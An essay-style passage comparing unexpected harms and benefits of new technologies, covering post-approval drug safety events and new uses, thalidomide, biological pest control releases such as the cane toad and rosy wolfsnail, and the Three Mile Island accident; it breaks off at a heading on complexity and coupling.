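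Harmful and beneficial surprises also arise in the same way, because a drug acts wherever its target occurs in the body. Alpha blockers, for example, lower blood pressure by blocking receptors in the arteries. According to *Capturing the Unexpected Benefits of Medical Research* (Pritchard, 2001), the record of a London workshop, nobody knew when companies introduced the drugs that the urinary tract has the same receptors, and it took another twenty years to establish that they also relieve the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. *Mendelian randomization*, a paper on predicting such surprises from genetic data, classes both side effects and new uses as unintended effects.

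### Two counts that nearly match

Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new *boxed warnings* (the most serious kind, printed inside a black border on the label) and public safety communications. According to their abstract, in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, 71 of the drugs (32 per cent) had at least one such event. The 123 events included 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

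The best matching count of benefits is in *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses* (Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues, 2021). The paper covers 197 drugs that the FDA had approved since July 1997 and that faced generic competition by May 2020. Of these, 64 (again 32 per cent) gained at least one new approved use, for a total of 116 new uses.

There were 123 safety events for 222 drugs, or 0.55 per drug, and 116 new uses for 197 drugs, or 0.59 per drug. The rate of new uses is similar in a larger set of drugs. *Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2026) reports 511 new uses for 990 drugs approved between 1985 and 2014, or 0.52 per drug. At face value, new drugs bring about as many serious bad surprises as new uses.

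### Different drugs, different thresholds

The match is partly a coincidence, because the study of new uses followed its 197 drugs for an average of 16 years each (3,154 yearly observations), over four years longer than Downing's median. Safety events occurred about 4.7 times per 100 drug-years (one drug-year is one drug on the market for one year) and new uses about 3.7 times, so harms were slightly more frequent once time is taken into account.

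A longer follow-up would probably widen that lead. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study, which estimated that a drug has a 20 per cent chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and that only half of the new boxed warnings come in the first seven years. But new approved uses nearly stop once generic copies go on sale.

The choice of drugs has the opposite effect. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues left out biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, but 39 of Downing's 222 drugs were biologics. Some biologics gain many uses. The FDA approved adalimumab (Humira) for one disease in 2002, and by 2021 it had ten approved uses.

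Both counts also depend on how serious a surprise must be to be counted. Downing's team left out ordinary label changes, such as a newly listed side effect. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, included them and found that 69 per cent of the drugs had at least one safety-related change, but only 14.5 per cent had a severe one. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a study of 382 drugs in which those with standard approval averaged 0.68 safety-related changes per year and those with expedited approval averaged 0.94.

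Benefits can also be counted more loosely, by including uses that the FDA has not approved. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for these *off-label* uses, and they publish reports when one seems to help. For the 29 new drugs that the FDA approved in 1998, the medical literature of the next five years described 143 new uses, about one per drug per year.

| Threshold | Harmful surprises per 100 drug-years | New uses per 100 drug-years |
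|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4.7 (withdrawals, boxed warnings, safety communications) | 3.7 (uses the FDA approved) |
| Loose | 68 to 94 (any safety-related label change) | 99 (any use reported in print) |

Harms and benefits are similar in number at both thresholds, but the loose threshold is stricter for harms. A regulator has reviewed each label change, while a published new use may rest on a handful of patients. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues cite an estimate that 73 per cent of off-label use has little or no scientific support. If the same were true of the 99 published uses, about 27 would remain, and harms would outnumber benefits by about three to one.

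### Expected warnings and planned uses

Many boxed warnings added after approval concern dangers that were already known. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* counted 19 new boxed warnings in 562 drug-years for this one family of biologics. For 14 of them, the FDA had already issued a milder warning about the same danger, typically more than three years earlier. The other five warned of new dangers. Some of the milder warnings may themselves have come as surprises after approval, so the true share of unanticipated harms is probably higher than five in 19. Still, a new boxed warning often means that a known danger turned out worse than people had thought.

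Companies likewise plan many new uses. David McGibney, a former research executive at Pfizer, told the London workshop that the company listed possible uses for each molecule from its discovery onwards and tried to patent them all at the start. The timing of approvals fits this account. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues found that a drug was most likely to gain a new use one or two years after its first approval. Trials of a new use often take longer than that, so companies must have started many of them before the drug went on sale. New uses were also most common among cancer drugs, which companies have an obvious reason to try on more than one type of tumour.

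The 1998 drugs give a better idea of how many new uses were unplanned. Practising clinicians found 82 of the 143 new uses (57 per cent) without the involvement of drug companies or university researchers. Not all of these were surprises, because a doctor who knows how a drug works may have good reason to expect it to help with a related disease. Nobody has sorted the 116 approved uses this way, so the share of new benefits that were surprises is unknown.

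### How large the surprises were

A count gives every event the same weight. Three of the events in Downing's count were withdrawals. The painkiller valdecoxib and the irritable bowel syndrome drug tegaserod were withdrawn because of heart risks, and the psoriasis drug efalizumab because of a rare brain infection (Patient Care Online). Many of the other 120 events only led doctors to monitor patients more closely.

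The worst American drug harm of that period came from rofecoxib (Vioxx), another painkiller, which the FDA approved in 1999, two years too early for Downing's sample. Merck withdrew it in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Including rofecoxib would have added one withdrawal to the list, but its harm probably exceeded that of most of the other events combined.

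New uses vary just as much. Doctors long thought that beta blockers, which treat angina and high blood pressure, were dangerous in heart failure, and deaths did rise in a 1980s trial that started patients on a full dose of one of them, xamoterol. Later trials managed the dose more carefully. In one with nearly 4,000 patients, 7.2 per cent of those taking metoprolol died each year, against 11.0 per cent of those taking a placebo. Heart failure is common, so a reduction of that size saves many lives.

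Sales give a rough idea of how much new uses matter. In the London workshop report, Annetine Gelijns and Alan Moskowitz put later uses at 40 per cent of the revenue of the 20 best-selling American drugs of 1993. Pritchard and two colleagues found a share of 25 per cent in a British sample of 40 leading products. Nineteen of the British products had no later uses, while three earned more than 70 per cent of their sales from later uses. But revenue also includes sales from prescriptions that do patients no good, and there is no matching figure for harm.

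### What testing has already removed

Surprises that come after a drug's approval are those that testing in people missed. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a harm strikes a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 patients, a harm that strikes one in 100 is almost certain to appear, one that strikes one in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing, and one that strikes one in 10,000 has a 10 per cent chance. Even if one case appears, doctors may put it down to bad luck. Once a million people take the drug, a harm that strikes one in 10,000 produces about 100 cases.

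Testing therefore catches common harms that appear quickly but misses rare or slow ones. When a trial reveals a serious harm, the company usually abandons the drug, which then never appears in a count like Downing's. If a trial reveals an unexpected benefit, the company can develop the drug for that use. Pfizer was testing sildenafil for angina when volunteers on high doses had erections as an unexpected side effect. The company dropped the angina programme and spent up to two years reorganising its research around erectile dysfunction. By the time the FDA approved sildenafil as Viagra in 1998, treating erectile dysfunction was its intended use.

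Even the side effects known at approval tend to be underestimated. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (2026) compared early and later reports of the same cancer trials. The new drugs consistently looked safer, relative to the treatments they were tested against, in the early reports than in the later ones, partly because some damage builds up over months of treatment. The paper recommends treating the rates of side effects known at approval as "floor, not ceiling" estimates.

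For both reasons, the near-balance of unexpected harms and benefits after approval is weak evidence about technologies that companies sell without such tests. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale with no trial to screen out its common harms.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide shows how badly a count of events can mislead. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it in 1957 as a non-addictive sedative. Doctors soon found that it also relieved nausea and began giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness, with free sample packs from the makers. The drug was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*).

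Thalidomide damages an embryo between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, when the limbs, eyes and ears are forming. Morning sickness often begins in those weeks, so the discovery that the drug relieved nausea led women to take it at the most dangerous time. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, most visibly shortened or missing arms. As many as 40 per cent of the worst-affected babies died. Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified the cause in 1961, and the makers had withdrawn the drug from most countries by 1962.

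Reports that thalidomide damaged patients' nerves appeared soon after its launch but went largely unheeded. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the application, refused to approve the drug partly because of those reports, despite pressure from the company seeking approval. She also worried about its effects in pregnancy, which few others had considered. Grünenthal, the drug's German developer, maintains that it tested thalidomide by the standards of the time, but what it tested, and when it learned of the birth defects, are still in dispute. Ordinary tests might have missed the danger to fetuses anyway, because mice, the usual test animals, are much less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys.

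Thalidomide's unexpected benefits came later. In 1965 Jacob Sheskin reported that when he gave the drug to leprosy patients to help them sleep, their fever fell and their painful skin lesions cleared (*Thalidomide interaction with inflammation in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*). In 1994 researchers showed that it stops new blood vessels from growing, which suggested that it might starve tumours of blood, and by 1999 it had worked against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In 1998 the FDA approved it for the leprosy complication Sheskin had seen, and in 2006 for myeloma (*Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*).

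Thalidomide damages developing limbs and treats myeloma through the same mechanism. It binds to a protein called cereblon, which helps mark other proteins for destruction, and changes which ones are marked. This destroys proteins that myeloma cells need to survive, and in embryos it appears to destroy one that developing limbs need.

Thalidomide's record looks good when counted by event, with one withdrawal and two new uses. American records make it look even better because they start in 1998, when the FDA approved it as a leprosy drug with a boxed warning about birth defects already on the label. In Brazil, where leprosy is common, some patients have shared their pills with people who did not know the danger, and more children have been born with the same defects.

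### Detection asymmetry

Governments responded to thalidomide by building the system that now looks for harms. June Raine, who ran the post-licensing division of Britain's Medicines Control Agency, told the London workshop that the law required the agency to monitor the safety of medicines on sale but did not require it to look for benefits. A black triangle marked new drugs that needed close watching. Doctors reported suspected side effects on yellow cards, but had no equivalent card for reporting unexpected improvements in patients.

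The result is a *detection asymmetry*, a difference in how hard people look for harmful and beneficial surprises. It can make a technology look worse than it is, because a harm that one doctor notices is more likely to be recorded than a benefit that one doctor notices.

Incentives widen the gap between recorded harms and recorded benefits. A doctor who finds a new use for a drug can help their own patients but gains little from telling other doctors, as von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong (2017) argue in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations*. The doctor also risks a lawsuit if an off-label prescription goes wrong. *On-Label or Off-Label?* notes that existing systems already record side effects from off-label use, while few collect evidence of whether the use worked. Patients also contribute to the gap. *Using Social Media Data to Identify Potential Candidates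 for Drug Repurposing* cites a set of 3,600 online posts about medicines that described 1,260 harmful effects and 157 beneficial ones. The eight-to-one ratio may partly reflect the drugs' actual effects, since nobody knows how many benefits went unreported.

The search for harms sometimes reveals a benefit. Minoxidil was a blood pressure drug that also made patients' hair grow, which doctors recorded as a side effect until its maker began selling the drug as a treatment for baldness.

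The largest gap in testing new uses appears when a drug's patents run out. Until then, one company sells the drug and profits from every use, including those it adds later. Afterwards, any pharmacist can supply a cheap generic for any purpose. A company could still patent a new use, but it could not enforce the patent without suing patients who took the generic for that use. So nobody can recover the cost of a trial to show whether the new use works. Of the 511 new uses Budish and colleagues counted, the FDA approved only 23 after the drug had lost its protection.

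Companies can still protect pills that combine an old drug with another, and approvals of these pills more than doubled in the year that protection on the original drug ended. If scientists had simply run out of ideas by then, these approvals should have dried up as well.

Budish and colleagues compared drugs with longer and shorter protection to estimate how many uses are missing. Companies patent a drug before testing it, so a drug that needs long trials reaches the market with less of its patent left. On average, each extra year of protection was associated with 0.02 more new uses per drug. Across roughly 2,000 drugs, five more years would have produced 0.02 × 5 × 2,000 = 200 new uses, and twenty more years would have produced 800. They value each new use at $0.5 billion a year, assuming it would give 10,000 patients an extra year of healthy life worth $100,000 each, then halving the result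 because later uses tend to help less than the first.

The lower figure has some independent support. Using a different method, Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues estimated that their 197 drugs would have gained 134 new uses instead of 116 if competition from generics had not discouraged companies. That is 0.09 more per drug, close to the 0.10 behind the estimate of 200. The upper figure has much weaker support. Most drugs in the sample had between 5 and 15 years of protection, so estimating the effect of twenty more years goes far beyond the data. The method also assumes that drugs needing long trials have as many potential uses as other drugs, which may not be true.

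An untested use may also not work. Budish and colleagues' main example is metformin, a diabetes drug that became generic in 2002, just before doctors began to suspect that it might prevent or treat cancer. No company would pay for a large trial. Publicly funded researchers eventually ran one with more than 3,600 breast cancer patients, and in 2022 they reported that metformin did not stop the disease from coming back. It may still help against other cancers, but a list of suspected benefits will always include some that turn out not to be real when tested.

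The asymmetry does not always favour finding harms, either. While a drug has protection, the company has good reason to look for new uses but not for dangers, and Budish and colleagues note that firms may avoid new trials of a successful drug in case the results are bad. When trials stop, harms they would have revealed also go undiscovered.

Macedo, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Unintended effects of statins from observational studies in the general population*, gathered 90 studies of 48 possible unintended effects, both harmful and beneficial, of statins, which lower cholesterol. People taking statins had 22 per cent lower odds of a fracture and 26 per cent lower odds of a blood clot in a vein, but in the better studies these differences shrank to 3 and 8 per cent, small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason for the larger differences is that people who take a preventive drug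 for years tend to look after their health in other ways too. The odds of dementia were still about a quarter lower, but the studies disagreed widely.

Estimates of harm also shrank when the evidence improved. Statin users had 2.6 times the odds of muscle disease in the observational studies, but in randomised trials among people without heart disease the risk was almost the same with or without the drug. Other trials confirmed that statins occasionally cause serious muscle damage, in about one extra case per 10,000 people. Both the unexpected benefits and the unexpected harms were small compared with the prevention of heart attacks and strokes, for which doctors prescribe statins.

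## Biological control: species released to fight pests

Biological control means fighting a pest with another living thing, usually a predator, a parasite or a plant-eating insect. As with drugs, researchers have lists of releases, both successful and unsuccessful, so they can estimate how often releases do harm. The harm is harder to stop than with drugs, because a regulator can withdraw a drug, but people can seldom remove an insect or snail that has begun to breed in the wild.

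### How the method works

A plant or insect that causes little trouble in its native range can become a pest when trade carries it to places without the predators and parasites that kept it in check. In *classical biological control*, scientists import those natural enemies to control it. *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* describes the usual steps: scientists find where the pest came from, survey its enemies there, take some to a quarantine laboratory, test which other species they attack, then breed and release the ones that pass.

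The first famous success came in California, where an Australian insect called cottony cushion scale was ruining citrus growers. They had tried fumigating their trees with hydrogen cyanide. According to Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025), the entomologist Albert Koebele went to Australia in 1888 and found a beetle that eats the scale. Scientists released it near Los Angeles in April 1889, and by the end of the year the infestation was over.

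Sheppard, Paynter and colleagues (2020), in *The Application of Classical Biological Control*, a report for the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity, explain that a released species is meant to settle permanently and reduce the pest, though it rarely eradicates it. The effects of a release, good or bad, therefore last for decades, and a well-chosen species keeps working at little cost.

### Three notorious releases

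In 1935 Queensland's sugar industry imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released the young to eat the beetles whose grubs destroy cane roots. The toads hardly touched the pest, because the adult beetles feed on leaves well above the ground and the grubs live underground. The toad's skin contains a strong poison, and Australia has no native toads. Quolls (cat-sized marsupials), large lizards and snakes die after biting the toads, and their numbers have crashed in many places as the toads have spread. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned in 1936 that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal government had halted further releases by then, but it soon allowed them again.

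Sheppard and colleagues attribute such disasters to a time when nobody required a risk assessment. This defence fits the cane toad better than the rosy wolfsnail, an American predator. Officials released the wolfsnail on Pacific islands to control the giant African snail, a crop pest. Christensen, Cowie and colleagues (2021), in *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*, point out that Hawaii had regulated such releases since 1944 and that trained entomologists carried them out. Snail specialists objected from the start, predicting that the wolfsnail would destroy native snails without controlling the pest. Authorities kept introducing it to new islands into the 1990s, and nobody has shown that it controlled the giant African snail anywhere.

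The wolfsnail hunts other snails by following their slime trails, even up trees. In French Polynesia it preyed on *Partula*, tree snails that had no known natural predators and produced few young. Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, calculates that the wolfsnails on the island of Raiatea could eat at least 45,000 tree snails per hectare in a year, although a hectare held at most about 37,000 before the wolfsnails arrived. Three-quarters of the *Partula* species disappeared from the wild within a decade. Nobody monitored the first two releases, on Tahiti in 1974 and Moorea in 1977, and the first survey took place in 1980. Some small populations have since been found, and a breeding programme has returned one species to the wild from a stock that had shrunk to four snails. The wolfsnail is implicated in at least 134 snail extinctions across all the places it reached, according to *Millimeter-sized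 smart sensors reveal that a solar refuge protects tree snail*.

The third species, the cactus moth, did what Australians wanted. Prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, covered 24 million hectares of Australia by the 1920s, and many owners had abandoned their land. Between 1927 and 1931 the authorities released about 2.2 billion eggs of the South American moth (*Adapting to Climate Change with Opuntia*). Its caterpillars tunnel into the cactus pads and hollow them out. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* puts the area cleared at about 25 million hectares, so the moth evidently removed nearly all the infestation.

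Releasing the moth in Australia was safe because cacti are native only to the Americas. *Global Actions for Managing Cactus Invasions* reports no recorded damage to other plants by cactus-control species outside the Americas. But the moth's success led to its release in 1957 on the Caribbean island of Nevis, to clear cacti for cattle. By 1989 it had reached Florida, either by flying or in nursery plants. Varone, Benda and colleagues (2024), in *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum*, report that it has since spread to Texas and North Carolina. Mexico, which has more than three million hectares of wild prickly pear and a crop worth over $100 million a year, has eradicated it from two islands.

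Scientists now want to control the moth by releasing a second species, an Argentine wasp whose larvae grow inside the moth's caterpillars. APHIS, the US agency that licenses such releases, invited comments on the wasp until 10 October 2026 in its notice *Stakeholder Consultation for Proposed Environmental Release of Novel Biological Control Agents*.

### How often releases succeed, and how often they do harm

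The main database of insects released against other insects lists 6,158 introductions up to 2010. Of these, 2,007 (32.6 per cent) established a permanent population and 620 (10.1 per cent) gave satisfactory control. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* gives a lower failure rate, 74 per cent of species (1,764 of 2,384). But 1,764 is exactly 2,384 minus 620, so the paper appears to have subtracted the number of successful introductions from the number of species. A species that succeeded in five countries would count as five successes, so the true failure rate for species must be higher.

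Success rates also depend on what counts as success. EPPO's *Biological control in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of the foreign parasites established in the region reduced pests. The database implies a success rate of 31 per cent for established insects worldwide, but that figure includes only satisfactory control, while the Latin American figure includes any contribution to reducing a pest.

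Harm is much rarer in the records. Heimpel and Cock (2017) count 226 insect pests and 57 weeds that biological control has at least partly controlled since 1888, and at least ten introductions with unintended harmful consequences. They put the harmful share far below 1 per cent. The ten include only well-documented cases, each counted once, so the wolfsnail is a single entry regardless of how many islands it reached. The count also excludes the cactus moth, because nobody deliberately released it in the United States.

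The most detailed figures concern weeds. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, graded *non-target effects*, meaning damage to species that a released species was not meant to attack. Their five-step scale runs from "minimal" (occasional feeding) to "massive" (rapid decline or loss of a species), and "moderate" is the first step at which the plant's population suffers. Of 512 species released against weeds, 43 had attacked other plants, but only four had done moderate or worse damage. More than 99 per cent had therefore done no known significant damage.

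They also had enough information to grade 140 impacts, of which three were moderate, seven major and one massive. Each affected plant counts separately, so a single insect can appear several times. All eleven of these impacts came from the cactus moth and three weevils that attack thistles. The massive one was the moth's attack on a rare Florida cactus.

### Testing the reassuring figure

Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most programmes lacked follow-up studies, but argue that serious declines would probably have been noticed anyway. This is plausible for a conspicuous plant in a well-studied country, but less so for an obscure plant. Their denominator also includes insects that died out after release and had little chance to do harm, which lowers the calculated rate of harm. In New Zealand, about 36 per cent of the species released against weeds failed to establish.

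| Harm counted | Compared with | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Four insects that reduced other plants' populations | All 512 species released | 0.8% |
| The same four | About 330 species, if 36% failed to establish everywhere | 1.2% |
| The same four | 51 species, if researchers had properly checked only one in ten | 8% |

The last row is an illustration, since nobody knows what share of releases had a proper check, and it is probably too pessimistic. New Zealand funds years of monitoring and nationwide surveys, and Undark reports that these have found occasional attacks on other plants but no major damage. That is better evidence than a lack of reports from places where nobody looked, but New Zealand is also known for careful approvals, so its record may not be typical.

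The number of minor attacks on record depends on how hard people search. For *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019) searched theses, unpublished reports and messages from researchers as well as journals. They found that 60 of 457 species, or 13.1 per cent, had attacked other plants, compared with Suckling and Sforza's 8.4 per cent. Part of the gap arises because Hinz and colleagues used a broader definition, which included brief damage by insects that had run out of their target weed.

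Havens, Jolls and colleagues (2019) were more critical. In *Risks and Rewards*, they reviewed the same literature as Suckling and Sforza and judged the reassuring conclusions overstated. Most studies had too little data or the wrong design to measure effects on either the weed or other plants. According to Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?*, fewer than 3 per cent of more than 425 papers both had a design good enough to detect a decline in the weed and found a measurable effect on it. The rest were not necessarily badly designed, since they include any sound studies that found no effect. But if researchers seldom measured the intended effect properly, they probably did no better with side effects.

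Biological control scientists Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019) objected in *Comment on Havens and colleagues (2019)* that the review had excluded long-term monitoring merely because it lacked untreated comparison sites, and that every harm it cited came from the field's early programmes. The first objection is fair, because ecological change can take longer and cover more ground than a controlled experiment. The second is weaker, because harms from early releases have had more time to appear. The cactus moth, for example, took 32 years to get from Nevis to Florida.

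### Harm through the food web

Most counts of harm from released insects cover direct attacks on other species, but an insect can also do damage while attacking only its target. Two kinds of fly released in North America against spotted knapweed, a European weed, lay their eggs in its flower heads and attack no other plant on the continent. They multiplied but did little harm to the knapweed, and their larvae became winter food for deer mice, which carry a hantavirus that can kill people. Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway found in 2006 that infected mice were more than three times as common where the flies were present.

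Suckling and Sforza list this case as hypothetical and expect any effect to fade once the knapweed declines. By the same reasoning, a partial failure can be riskier than a success. An insect that destroys its weed declines as its food runs out, but one that leaves the weed standing can remain abundant for decades and feed its predators.

Successful biological control can also have indirect effects. Beetles that cleared St John's wort in parts of the United States left room for other weeds. Beetles released against saltcedar, an invasive shrub, stripped vegetation where the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher nests, and the US government stopped people from moving the beetles between states. The overall effect on the birds is unclear because they also eat the beetles.

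### What stricter testing changed

Before a release, scientists now try to establish the insect's *host range*, the set of species it can live on. They list the weed's relatives, starting with the closest, along with valuable or threatened local species, and check in quarantine whether the insect will eat them or lay eggs on them. They start with close relatives because these tend to share the chemistry that attracts the insect. In the survey by Hinz and colleagues, 76 per cent of the attacks were on plants in the same family as the weed.

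Until about 1960, scientists tested species meant to control weeds only on crops, or not at all, before releasing them. For the next thirty years they also tested them on relatives of the weed, usually ones from its home region. They began routinely testing wild plants native to the place of release only in about 1990. One of the harmful thistle weevils was released in North America in the late 1960s, under the older approach. Scientists had tested it on a single native thistle, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it. The weevil now attacks several native thistles, including the threatened Pitcher's thistle. The damage was foreseeable because the weevil was already known to live on several kinds of thistle in Europe, but protecting wild thistles was not a priority at the time.

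Of the species first released up to 1960, 18.2 per cent attacked plants other than their target weed, compared with 9.9 per cent of those released from 1991 to 2008. This drop could just about be due to chance, but the share whose attacks could persist without the target weed fell more clearly, from 12 to 1 per cent. Undark reports that about 5 per cent of species released between 2009 and 2016 attacked other plants. That figure is likely to rise, because attacks take time to occur and be published. Hinz and colleagues left out releases after 2008 for this reason.

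Of the 132 distinct attacks in the survey, 70 were predictable from what scientists knew before the release. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant. The remaining four involved plants that had passed a test, and none of those plants suffered significant damage. Most of the surprises therefore came from leaving plants off the test list, a fault that better lists can correct. The survey groups attacks that scientists predicted with those they could have predicted, so it does not show how many warnings went unheeded.

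Host-range tests are no help when the released species eats almost anything. Christensen and colleagues object that officials have assessed generalist snail predators with methods suited to specialised insects. They know of no case in the Pacific where such a predator has been shown to control its target. Anyone who judged the wolfsnail by the rate of harm from weed-eating insects would have badly underestimated its danger. The tests also miss indirect effects through the food web. Heimpel and Cock found no documented direct harm from species first introduced after the 1960s, but they did find indirect harm from introductions as late as the 1990s.

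Caution can also delay or prevent useful releases. Testing and approval in the United States can take 3 to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million. New successes fell from about four a year in the two decades before 1998 to 1.2 a year from 1998 to 2012, according to Heimpel and Cock, though newer releases have had less time to succeed. Cage tests can also overstate the risk to other plants. In South Africa, three beetles proposed against invasive nightshades fed on aubergines in the laboratory. Scientists released them anyway because nobody had ever found the beetles damaging aubergines in their native range. One now heavily suppresses its target, and its only recorded damage is to one private aubergine patch.

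Leaving a pest alone is sometimes riskier than releasing a species to control it. After a gall wasp reached Hawaii in 2005 and began killing the native wiliwili tree, conservationists started storing seeds in case the tree died out. In 2008 officials released a second wasp, whose young eat the gall wasp, and the tree survived.

### Helpful arrivals nobody planned

Scientists who release a species on purpose expect it to control the pest, so the surprises are nearly all harms. Beneficial surprises come mostly from natural enemies that arrived by accident. For example, in 1795 people brought a cochineal insect to India, believing it was the species that yields red dye. It was a close relative, useless for dye, but it destroyed a prickly pear that had overrun northern India. According to *Role of Biological Control in Management of Invasive Exotic Arthropod Pests*, this gave people the idea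 of using insects to control weeds, and from 1863 they spread the insect deliberately.

Accidental arrivals of beneficial species may be common. *A fortuitous find* cites an estimate that 43 per cent of the beneficial foreign insects and related animals in the United States came this way. The estimate is based on parasites of scale insects, which travel unusually easily because their hosts are tiny and stay fixed to plants, so it may not hold for other groups. The samurai wasp, an Asian species that attacks the eggs of a crop-damaging stink bug, arrived before scientists had finished assessing its safety. They had been testing it in quarantine for years when others found it living wild in Maryland, and genetic tests showed that the wild wasps had not escaped from the laboratory.

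Like the counts of serendipitous discoveries, the 43 per cent covers only beneficial cases, so it doesn't show how many accidental arrivals do harm. *Pathways for accidental biocontrol* (Fenn-Moltu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer because it starts with all the predatory and parasitic insects that inspectors caught. US border officials intercepted such insects 35,312 times from 1913 to 2018, and specialists identified 196 species among them. A quarter of these species had been deliberately used as control agents somewhere in the world, and 4.6 per cent had documented harmful effects on wildlife or people. Two-thirds of the species were generalists, which today's host-range tests are designed to keep out.

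## Three Mile Island and normal accident theory

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979. The accident led the American sociologist Charles Perrow to argue that in some engineered systems the parts will sooner or later interact in a way that nobody foresaw, and that no amount of care can prevent it. He called the result a *normal accident*.

### The accident

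In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the uranium fuel to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, at first about 6 per cent of full power, so it needs cooling long after shutdown.

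The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the main sequence of events. The official commission of inquiry, appointed by President Carter, worked out the timing.

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, and the reactor followed within seconds.
2. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves shut after a test, so no water got through. The operators discovered this eight minutes later.
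3. Pressure in the reactor's water rose, and a relief valve on the pressuriser opened to let steam out. It should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open.
4. A lamp in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The lamp showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical command to open.
5. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. The pressuriser's gauge showed a high and rising level, partly because water was moving up towards the open valve and partly because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank. No instrument measured the water around the fuel.
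6. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could not control the pressure and might damage the pipes. They cut the emergency flow to a trickle.
7. The main circulating pumps began to shake, because they were now moving a mixture of water and steam. The operators switched them off between 73 and 100 minutes into the accident. The water then dropped below the top of the fuel.
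8. At 6.22 a.m. a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the relief valve and had a second valve closed behind it. By then more than a third of the cooling water had escaped.

The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

About half the fuel melted and all of it was damaged, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a page from NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade body. The containment building held. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of a chest X-ray, and that anyone at the site boundary would have received less than 100 millirem, roughly a year's natural background. If the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by about 5 per cent per sievert (100,000 millirem), the combined dose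 would cause about one extra cancer death among the two million. Some 400,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect one more. Perrow suggested in 1981 that the plant might have released much more radiation than officials acknowledged.

### The warnings

Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* lists several earlier events that look like warnings. The same kind of relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants and once at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 one stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at about 9 per cent of its capacity, and they found the fault before any damage occurred.

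An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, investigated the Ohio incident. He and his superior urged the company by memo to tell its customers not to cut the cooling too early. The memo went to the customer service division, which worried that keeping the pumps on would overfill the pressuriser. Months later an engineer asked about it at the water cooler, got an offhand reply that he found ambiguous, and did not follow up. Meanwhile, Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at a utility considering a similar reactor, had described almost the same sequence of events in a report. The NRC received it in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978, but neither passed it on to the operators.

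Perrow argued that such warnings are recognizable as warnings only after an accident. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and the Babcock & Wilcox office that did not act on the memo had other urgent business. An operator who had read everything would still have needed to know which kind of accident was under way. This is a good argument about the earlier valve failures, which were a few items among thousands, but it is much weaker for the memo, because its writers had identified the right danger and the right remedy before the accident. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins similarly argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island resulted from ordinary management failures.

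After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told operators to keep the emergency pumps on. According to Perrow, following this advice proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the company moved back towards its old instructions.

So the accident was partly a surprise and partly the result of a failure to heed a warning. Engineers at the manufacturer and the NRC had records of the stuck valve and the mistaken response, but the operators did not, and even experts at the site found the instrument readings baffling that morning. The President's commission put most of the blame on the operators, but a consulting firm that studied their conduct for the NRC blamed the design of the equipment, the way it presented information, the procedures and the training.

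### Complexity and coupling

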